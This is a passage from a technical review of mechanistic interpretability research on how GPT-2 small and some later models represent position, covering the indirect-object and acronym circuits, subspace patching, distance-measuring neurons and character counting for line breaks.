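logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. T works the same way for the name, with 0 for an unrelated name. All six predictions from this formula are too low. Adding a constant of 0.28 reduces the average error from about 0.28 to 0.10, so the two signals do combine almost additively. The constant could come from other parts of the model that favour "Mary" slightly.

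The position signal comes from the heads that are active at the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that reversing this signal in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as reversing it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the repeated name in those outputs had less than 8 per cent of the effect. The S-inhibition heads probably get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

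### Absolute position, distance or order

In the example prompt, with the usual marker at position 0, "Mary" is at position 2 and the two copies of "John" are at 4 and 10. Swapping the first two names moves the first "John" to position 2 and increases the distance between the copies from 6 to 8. It also makes "John" the first name instead of the second and puts it before "and" instead of after. The reversed prompts therefore cannot show which of these changes matters.

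Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two copies, but they called this an open problem. They tested only absolute position, by inserting S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. If the outputs had encoded absolute position, they would have indicated the wrong place in the original prompt.

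Kissane and colleagues also tested distance. Three features in their sparse autoencoder for layer 5 mattered for this task, and all three seemed to respond to a repeated name that had appeared earlier before or after "and". They replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. The percentages in the last two rows below are relative to deleting those outputs.

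| Altered prompt | Absolute position | Distance between copies | Order of names | Side of "and" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two names swapped | changes | changes | changes | changes | 3.55 falls to −0.99 |
| Longer opening | changes | same | same | same | 3.56 becomes 3.57 |
| New names, longer opening and extra text between the copies | changes | changes | same | same | 93% kept |
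| "and" becomes "alongside" | same | same | same | no "and" | 43% kept |

The third row is strong evidence against distance, at least for the induction heads in those two layers. The duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3, so this test did not cover them.

The last row suggests that the side of "and" matters, not just order. But it does not support Kissane and colleagues' hypothesis that only the side matters, because nearly half of the effect remained without the word. Perhaps "alongside" partly acts as "and" does, or some of the signal reflects order.

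Induction heads attend to the token after the earlier copy of the name, which suggests a simple reason why "and" matters. If the repeated name is "John", that token is "went" in "Mary and John went" but "and" in "John and Mary went". An induction head could therefore produce different outputs in the two cases because it reads different words, without computing a position. This fits the results for layers 5 and 6, though nobody seems to have tested it directly.

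*InversionView* (2024) studied one of these heads, L5H5, by training a decoder to generate other inputs that give the head nearly the same output. The generated sentences had different names, but the repeated name was always the first to appear. In one of them, the two copies were 13 tokens apart instead of 8, which is further evidence against distance. All the examples shown began with the same five words, so they can't show whether absolute position matters.

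Later work generally treats the position signal as binary. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has separate variables for the subject's name and its position, which can only be first or second. This is enough to predict the answer, but it does not show how the model distinguishes the two positions.

### A direction for first or second

If the signal has only two values, a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found such a direction from the weights. They split each S-inhibition head's output matrix into one-dimensional components and measured how closely each aligns with what the name mover L9H9 reads. In most heads, removing the best-matched component reduced L9H9's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent.

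One component of L8H10 had a particularly clear effect. Using 200 prompts, Merullo and colleagues replaced the head's whole output with a point on that component's line. Moving the point one way shifted L9H9's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so the keys at the two names must already have marked them as first and second. Merullo and colleagues also report a three-dimensional subspace that picks out items by their place in longer lists. Knowing only whether an item comes before or after "and" isn't enough to do this, so the model must have more detailed information about order.

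Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for a position direction by optimisation and showed how the method can mislead. Let a and b be the same component's activations on two prompts that differ only in the order of the names, and let v be a direction of length 1. Subspace patching changes b to

b + (v · a − v · b) v

so that it matches a along v and stays the same in every other direction. If the answer changes accordingly, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the position signal.

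Their toy network shows why this doesn't follow. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch transfers the input even though it doesn't change the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. It works because the difference in the unused first number makes the second number nonzero.

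This effect can occur in GPT-2 small's MLP blocks because each block maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations do not change the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda compared a direction in the layer 8 MLP with one in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

| What the patch changes | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
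| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100 per cent would leave the two names level on average. The MLP direction seems important when patched alone, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the original answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' choice between the names. Its effect is close to that of reversing the position signal in the S-inhibition heads, where Wang and colleagues found a drop from 3.55 to −0.99, or 128 per cent.

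Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden activations swaps the real and misleading directions. They also concede that an MLP could contain two position signals that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely in GPT-2 small. The earlier finding that this MLP contributes little to the task supports their view. The dispute doesn't affect the residual-stream direction.

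One direction is still not enough to control the answer fully. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small subspaces that control the answer at the second "John" and at the last token. In GPT-2 small, its one-dimensional interventions reversed the answers only partly, with a score of 0.36 on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means complete reversal, while a larger subspace reversed them almost completely. Some of the difference could come from the name signal, since the aim was to control the answer rather than position alone.

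*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) also supports the importance of the S-inhibition heads, reporting that three of the four form the smallest sufficient set of heads in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 0.9. No single head scored above 0.073, and no pair scored above 0.466. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, the five GPT-2 small models that Stanford retrained needed only two or three heads, while the original needed four of the heads tested.

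Sparse autoencoder features can track the answer instead of the position signal. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last token's vector at layer 9 and found at least one feature for each of 16 names that was much more active when that name was the right answer. The paper treats these features as correlational evidence. Two of the name movers are in layer 9, so the features may just reflect a name those heads have already copied.

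### Eight heads for acronyms

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo used 800 invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)". The tokenizer splits each noun into a capital letter and the rest of the word. GPT-2 small's logit for each correct letter was on average 2.22 higher than its logit for the highest-scoring wrong letter, or odds of about 9 to 1.

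The acronym circuit consists of four letter-mover heads (L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4), three previous-token heads (L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11) and L5H8. Letter movers attend to the capital letter of the correct word and copy it to the output. The previous-token heads move some information about the preceding word to each capital, and L5H8, L8H11 and L10H10 then move it to the position where the model predicts the next letter. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages, these eight heads matched or slightly exceeded the full model's performance. Five of the eight also belong to the indirect-object circuit, where L9H9 is a name mover.

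For the second and third letters, the model can use the previous letter of the acronym to determine which capital comes next. Changing that letter in the prompt considerably impaired performance. The first letter has no previous letter to use, so at the opening bracket the letter movers need some information about position to select the first of the three capitals.

### Position from attention to the marker

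García-Carrasco and colleagues first swapped the position embeddings of pairs of capitals, which barely affected the letter movers' attention. They then tested whether the capitals get their position from how much attention earlier heads give to the marker at position 0. That attention tends to fall as the causal mask lets in more tokens.

If a head attended equally to every available token, the numbers would be as follows.

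| Capital | Position | Attention to the marker | With 20 extra tokens after the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/23 = 0.0435 |
| Second | 4 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 1/25 = 0.0400 |
| Third | 6 | 1/7 = 0.143 | 1/27 = 0.0370 |

The first capital then gets more than twice as much of the marker's value vector as the third, and this difference can affect the letter movers' keys. If a letter mover's query at the bracket scores higher against keys with more of the marker's vector, the head will attend most to the first capital and copy its letter.

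To test this, García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the amounts of attention that a head gave to the marker from the first and third capitals. They did this for each head separately, then together for all the heads where the swap had reduced performance by at least 1 per cent. The combined change strongly affected L8H11's attention when the model was predicting the first letter. When they also swapped the position embeddings, the average prediction moved from the first letter to the third, although the marker swap caused most of the change in attention. The second and third letters were less affected.

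This is good evidence that attention to the marker carries position information, but weaker evidence that the information comes from the mask, because a head's attention to the marker can itself depend on the position embeddings. In L1H3, for example, a regression on W_pos explains almost all of the variation in this attention. The embedding swap is evidence against this explanation, because if a capital's own position embedding determined how much it attended to the marker, swapping the embeddings should have swapped the amounts of attention too. But García-Carrasco and colleagues report how the swap affected the letter movers' attention, not how it affected early heads' attention to the marker. The swap was also mild, since it moved each embedding only four places, and Yedidia found that averaging W_pos in groups of ten did little harm.

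The results for neighbouring capitals are harder to explain. Swapping the first and second capitals' attention to the marker had almost no effect on the letter movers, and García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that the two amounts are too close together. But under equal attention, they differ by 0.133, about 70 per cent of the gap between the first and third. If a letter mover attends to the capital with the most attention to the marker, the swap should make it switch to the second capital. Either the real amounts differ from those in the table, or the letter movers also depend on something else.

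No later re-examination of the acronym circuit seems to have appeared.

### Two meanings of position

In the indirect-object circuit, the last token carries a signal about the position of the repeated name. The name movers use this signal to determine which of the two names to avoid, and it changes little with a longer opening or more text between the copies. In the acronym circuit, each capital stores information about its own position, which appears to depend on the distance from the start of the input.

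The acronym prompts don't establish this dependence, because all of them begin with "The" and have their first capital at position 2. Adding 20 tokens before the phrase would test it. Under equal attention, the gap between the first and third capitals would shrink from 0.190 to 0.006, so the first letter should become much harder to predict. If performance didn't drop, the letter movers would probably be using the order of the words instead.

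The two kinds of position could still be connected through L9H9, which is part of both circuits. Merullo and colleagues' experiment implies that this head's keys mark names as first or second, but it doesn't show where the marks come from. They could come from attention to the marker, as García-Carrasco and colleagues propose for the capitals. This could be tested by swapping that attention between "Mary" and "John", keeping the S-inhibition heads' outputs unchanged, and checking whether L9H9 then selects the wrong name.

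## Distances across long contexts and positions within a sentence

Each position embedding identifies one of 1,024 places in the input. It does not directly supply the distance between two tokens or a token's place in its sentence, so GPT-2 small would have to compute both from other signals. The evidence that it does so is weaker than that for previous-token heads or the attention sink.

### The distance between two copies of a token

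In *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally*, an unrefereed forum post from October 2025, Gibson describes a way to compute how far apart two copies of a token are. Gibson says only that GPT-2 "appears" to use this mechanism. The post explains a toy version and gives no measurements from the model.

The toy version assumes that the position vectors lie on a smooth curve. One attention head outputs the current token's position vector, p_i, and another outputs −p_j, where p_j is the position vector of that token's earlier copy. Together they write the difference p_i − p_j to the residual stream, in directions that nothing else uses. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly straight, so the difference points along the curve and its length is proportional to i − j.

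A dot product with the curve's direction would give the distance, but that direction changes along the curve. The construction therefore places reference points, which Gibson calls sentries, at regular intervals. Each sentry has a pair of neurons that switch on only when the current token is nearby. In slightly simplified form, let t be the curve's direction at the sentry, let D = t · (p_i − p_j), and let g be a signal that is positive near the sentry and strongly negative elsewhere. The two neurons compute

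A = ReLU(g + D) and B = ReLU(g − D)

and a later step subtracts B from A. The result is 2D as long as g is larger than |D|, and zero when both neurons are off.

Suppose a circle of radius 1 has 500 positions per turn, with a sentry at position 125 and copies of a token at positions 110 and 130. Then D is sin(2π × 5/500) + sin(2π × 15/500), or 0.250. Neighbouring positions are 0.0126 apart, so the estimated distance is 19.9 positions, compared with a true distance of 20. If g is 1, the neurons' values are 1.25 and 0.75. If noise raises g to 1.3, they become 1.55 and 1.05, but the difference is still 0.50. Gibson compares this to twisted-pair cable, in which two wires pick up the same interference and the receiver subtracts one signal from the other.

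One sentry is not enough for the whole circle. With the direction at position 125, copies at positions 230 and 250 would seem only 2.5 positions apart. Near the edge of a sentry's stretch, g falls below |D|, so one neuron switches off and the noise no longer cancels. Gibson acknowledges the noise at these transitions. He adds that the curve must not come close to crossing itself and that a longer curve needs more sentries.

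The mechanism is also local. On the circle, the estimate stops growing once the copies are a quarter of a turn apart. In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token heads also divide their attention between the current token and the earlier copy. If the earlier copy gets a share w, the head's position output is wp_j + (1 − w)p_i, and subtracting p_i leaves only w(p_j − p_i). The table gives the resulting signal for a head that always splits its attention evenly, roughly like L0H5, and for one whose kernel falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens, roughly like L0H1.

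| True distance | Estimate from the full difference | Signal with an even split | Signal with a decaying kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 60 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 12.6 |
| 125 | 79.6 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 46.8 | 23.4 | 0.8 |

These figures assume that the circle is perfect and that the current token is exactly at the sentry. With the decaying kernel, a copy 125 tokens back gives a weaker signal than one 20 tokens back. A head like L0H1 could therefore help measure short distances but not long ones.

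### A neuron that responds to distant copies

An earlier unrefereed post, *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2*, contains the fuller evidence from GPT-2 small. It traces how attention head L0H5 affects neuron 1168 in the layer 0 MLP, and announces a follow-up on the twisted-pair idea.

Let c(i) be what L0H5 contributes to the neuron's input when it attends to position i. In the post's calculation from the weights, c(i) falls nearly linearly as i increases and crosses zero at about position 500. Suppose a token at position 500 also occurred at position 200. L0H5 gives each copy about half of its attention, so it contributes about (c(500) + c(200))/2, which is more than the c(500) it would contribute if the token had no earlier copy.

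That alone cannot identify a repeated token, since a new token at position 100 gets a higher contribution still. The rest of layer 0 largely removes this ambiguity. Heads such as L0H3, which attend to the last few tokens, contribute an amount that depends on the current position, and in the text the post examines, the other heads' contributions roughly cancel the slope from L0H5. After the first 200 positions, the combined contribution for a new token averages about −0.2. A repeated token adds

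Σ_j w_j (c(i_j) − c(i))

where i is the current position and the i_j are the positions of all the copies, including the current one. Because c is nearly linear, this term is proportional to the average distance of the copies. An average distance of 100 tokens raises the neuron's input by about 1.0.

This method is coarser than the sentries but has a longer range. It needs only one direction along which position increases steadily, such as the axis of the helix, and it works across hundreds of tokens without switching between neurons. However, the neuron responds to an average. If L0H5 attends equally to all copies, earlier copies 50 and 350 tokens back have the same effect as a single copy 267 tokens back.

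The neuron's strongest activations on Neuronpedia fit this account. Some are on key terms that occur perhaps once a paragraph. Very common words don't activate it, since their copies are close together. But the post treats LayerNorm as linear, does not examine how the token embedding affects the neuron, and plots the heads' contributions for only one verse of the Bible. It also does not address whether later layers use the neuron.

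Neither post identifies a pair of neurons that works like a sentry's pair, and no later publication seems to either. A simple test would keep a repeated token at a fixed position, move its earlier copy back step by step, and record the activation of every neuron in layer 0. In a sentry's pair, one neuron's activation should rise as the other's falls when the distance changes, and both neurons should switch off when the whole prompt moves to another part of the input.

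### Recency over hundreds of tokens

A head may favour recent tokens without computing a distance. Not every head in GPT-2 small favours recent tokens, since L0H5 and L0H11 have near-uniform kernels. The most systematic measurements over lags of several hundred tokens come from other models with the same architecture.

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch. Their test prompt listed 500 common tokens in random order and then repeated the list exactly. For each head, they averaged the attention scores from the second list to the first at every lag, where lag 0 is the earlier copy of the current token and a positive lag means a token after that copy. The earlier copy is 500 tokens back, so a lag of +300 is 200 tokens back and a lag of −300 is 800 tokens back.

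In the model trained on WikiText-103, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, heads in early layers favoured recent tokens or those at the very start of the context, while heads in later layers favoured recent tokens and those just after the earlier copy. To isolate recency in the heads that peaked just after that copy, Mistry and colleagues left out lags between −50 and +50 and fitted a straight line to the rest. The scores rose by an average of 0.0029 for each token closer to the present. If these scores enter softmax unchanged, a token 300 places nearer gets about 2.4 times the weight. This preference is mild, and a good match in content could easily outweigh it.

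The straight line may be peculiar to the small WikiText-103 dataset. Models trained on up to 10 billion tokens of web text had more complicated curves, so Mistry and colleagues did not calculate a slope for them. The induction heads in these models also put a larger share of their attention on the token after the earlier copy, averaging about 0.016 after 1 billion training tokens and 0.05 after 10 billion, compared with 0.0024 in the WikiText model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on far more text than WikiText-103, so its heads may be more like those in the web-text models.

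Scaling the position embeddings by factors from 0 to 2 during training left the WikiText model's perplexity at 19.7 or 19.8, although larger scales increased the induction score. As in the experiments by Haviv and colleagues, a model of this kind does not need position embeddings if it is trained without them.

### Moving a sentence to later positions

A trained model that relies on its position embeddings might still treat a sentence the same way wherever it starts. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* by adding the same number k to the position of every token in a sentence, which changes the absolute positions but keeps the distances between tokens.

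All the models performed poorly when every position was shifted, including that of the marker at the start. Keeping the marker at its usual position helped considerably, so the reported tests use this setup. With a shift of k = 100, the positions run 0, 101, 102 and so on. The improvement makes sense for GPT-2, whose attention sink depends on the embedding for position 0.

The main test used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Shifting the positions substantially reduced the scores of GPT-2, OPT and BART, while RoBERTa, which fills in blanks using text on both sides, was less affected. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift. This figure may describe GPT-2 medium, because Sinha and colleagues used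 both the small and medium models and compare the result with a "similarly sized" OPT 350M.

The other results are less informative about GPT-2. The prompting experiments used only OPT, after initial tests in which GPT-2 behaved similarly. The fine-tuning experiments included GPT-2, but their scores are averaged over all the models.

The shifted input has a gap that never occurs in training, so the results do not show that GPT-2 understands a sentence less well when it follows 100 tokens of real text. At the third token, W_pos supplies a position just above 100, but the causal mask lets the token attend to only a few tokens. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between these two sources of position information causes the poor results in GPT-2 and OPT. The mask gives the most precise position information near the start, so a conflict would be easiest to detect there. Yedidia's averaging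 of neighbouring embeddings left the two sources in approximate agreement, which may be why it did so little harm.

The same manipulation could show whether the positional heads in layers 1 and 2 get their signal from W_pos or from the mask, but Sinha and colleagues measured only the models' final predictions.

### Which word of the sentence?

For many purposes, a token's place in its sentence is more useful than its place in the input. A word can be one token or several, so "the previous word" is not a fixed number of tokens back. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, an informal write-up of a few hours' work, Nanda asks whether GPT-2 small computes its own word count. The idea came from the indirect-object circuit, whose position signal still works when researchers move it between prompts with the names in different places.

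Nanda gave the model a fixed opening of about 19 tokens, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. He trained a logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict the word's position among the seven. The training and test prompts used different words. The probe worked well for the first few words and less well for later ones, but Nanda did not record its accuracy.

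If each word is equally likely to have one, two or three tokens, the best possible guess at the word from absolute position alone is right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent by chance. More importantly, Nanda observed that at any fixed position the probe's guesses still leaned towards the correct word, which position alone cannot explain.

A simpler cue could explain some of it. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word's first token, so a word whose last token begins with a space has only one token. If we know only that a word ends at the fourth token after the opening, it is three times as likely to be the second word as the third. The odds are 1.5 to 1 if that token begins with a space and 6 to 1 if it does not. A probe could improve its guesses by combining position with this cue, without counting words. Nanda lists both problems.

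In *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, Baldwin and Newkirk, two students at Northwestern University, repeated the experiment with ten random words and found an accuracy of about 75 per cent after layer 3. Chance is 10 per cent, but the best guess from position alone would reach about 48 per cent with Nanda's mixture of word lengths. They used a different word list, so this figure could be quite different for their data. Position alone would also produce the pattern they found across words. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is almost perfect for the first word, falls to 0.48 for the ninth, and recovers to 0.77 for the last, which has no later word to confuse it with.

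They then used real sentences from presidential speeches and the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. Because sentence lengths vary, they grouped word positions into bins of roughly equal size.

| Text | Bins | Probe on GPT-2 small | Probe on an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown corpus | 5 | 79.5% | about 20% |
| Brown corpus | 10 | 62.8% | about 10% |
| Presidential speeches | 5 | 63.9% | about 20% |
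| Presidential speeches | 10 | 44.8% | about 10% |
| Presidential speeches | 20 | 30.2% | about 5% |

The comparison with an untrained model shows that the probe cannot produce these results from random vectors. It does not measure how much a trained position embedding contributes, so a probe on the matching rows of W_pos would be a better control for that. In one example, the direction for the start of a sentence was active after real sentence breaks but not after the initials in "George R. R. Martin", so the probe was doing more than detecting full stops.

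Nanda's guess at the circuit would also explain why the count gets worse later in a sentence. Suppose a head gives a score of 3 to the full stop before the sentence, 1 to every token that begins with a space, and a score low enough to ignore to everything else. After n tokens that begin with a space, those tokens together receive n/(7.39 + n) of the head's attention. This share rises by 0.094 from the first word to the second, but by only 0.023 from the tenth to the eleventh. The count from the causal mask also grows in shrinking steps, but this one restarts at each sentence. A later MLP could turn it into separate directions for the first few words.

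Neither experiment changed the residual stream, so neither shows that GPT-2 small uses a word count. Nanda proposes deleting the probe's directions and checking whether any head that attends to the previous word changes its pattern. Baldwin and Newkirk also leave interventions to future work.

### Counting characters to a line break

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence for a count of this kind in a later model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It examines how the model predicts line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the current line has 42 characters and the next word, " aluminum.", needs 10, so the line must end. The input does not state the width, the number of characters so far in the line or the length of any token.

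Averaging the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 characters gives a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 per cent of its variance. Attention heads in the first two layers build this curve. For the first several tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the previous line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output estimates the count from an average token length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The heads switch at different points in the line. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93.

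Other heads, called boundary heads, compare the character count with the line width, which is represented on a separate curve at the line-break tokens. A boundary head's query and key weights rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. A helix would allow the same fixed rotation in GPT-2 small, but over tokens instead of characters. Several boundary heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain, and later layers compare that number with the length of the likely next word.

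What sets the study apart from the probing of GPT-2 small is its interventions. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues also changed the count directly by subtracting the average vector for 42 characters and adding the average for another number:

a_new = a − μ_42 + μ_c

Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Finally, they inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list code changes. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to "@@" instead, which disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

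They cite GPT-2's position embeddings as an early example of the same rippled geometry. In their simulation, points in a six-dimensional space attract their near neighbours, repel all the others, and settle into a curve with similar ripples. This somewhat supports the idea that the GPT-2 helix comes from fitting many distinguishable positions into few dimensions. But the simulation assumes that neighbouring points should be similar, and it does not explain why some models with learned position embeddings have no regular oscillation.

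### Training a model towards a helix

If a helix helps a model count, making the helix more regular might improve the model's predictions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B, which also has a helix-like curve for the number of characters in a line. Deleting the curve's three main directions after layer 5 sharply increased the model's errors in placing line breaks.

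They trained a small set of added weights to move the average vector for each count v towards an ideal helix,

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

where T is the number of characters per turn. This training never used the model's predictions. For comparison, they trained another set of weights in the usual way, to predict the line breaks. Both used lines of up to 150 characters, while the test included lines of up to 300.

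| Model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained towards the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training towards the helix removed nearly half of the error. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, about a tenth of the improvement from training. Copying other directions or the vectors from later layers recovered much more. The added weights evidently reduced the error mostly by changing something besides the helix. The model with the best predictions also had a much less regular helix than the one trained for regularity, so a curve's regularity is a poor guide to how well a model counts.

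Most of these tests have no published counterpart in GPT-2 small. Wang came closest to ablating the curve by deleting the two leading directions of W_pos, which impaired the copying of repeated text. Nobody appears to have replaced the average vector for one word count or duplicate distance with the average for another, found a head that aligns two such counts at an offset, or trained the model towards an ideal helix. The line-break task would be a reasonable place to start. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues note that even tiny models can do it with enough context, and cite earlier work that found this ability in a model with 70 million parameters, little more than half the size of GPT-2 small.
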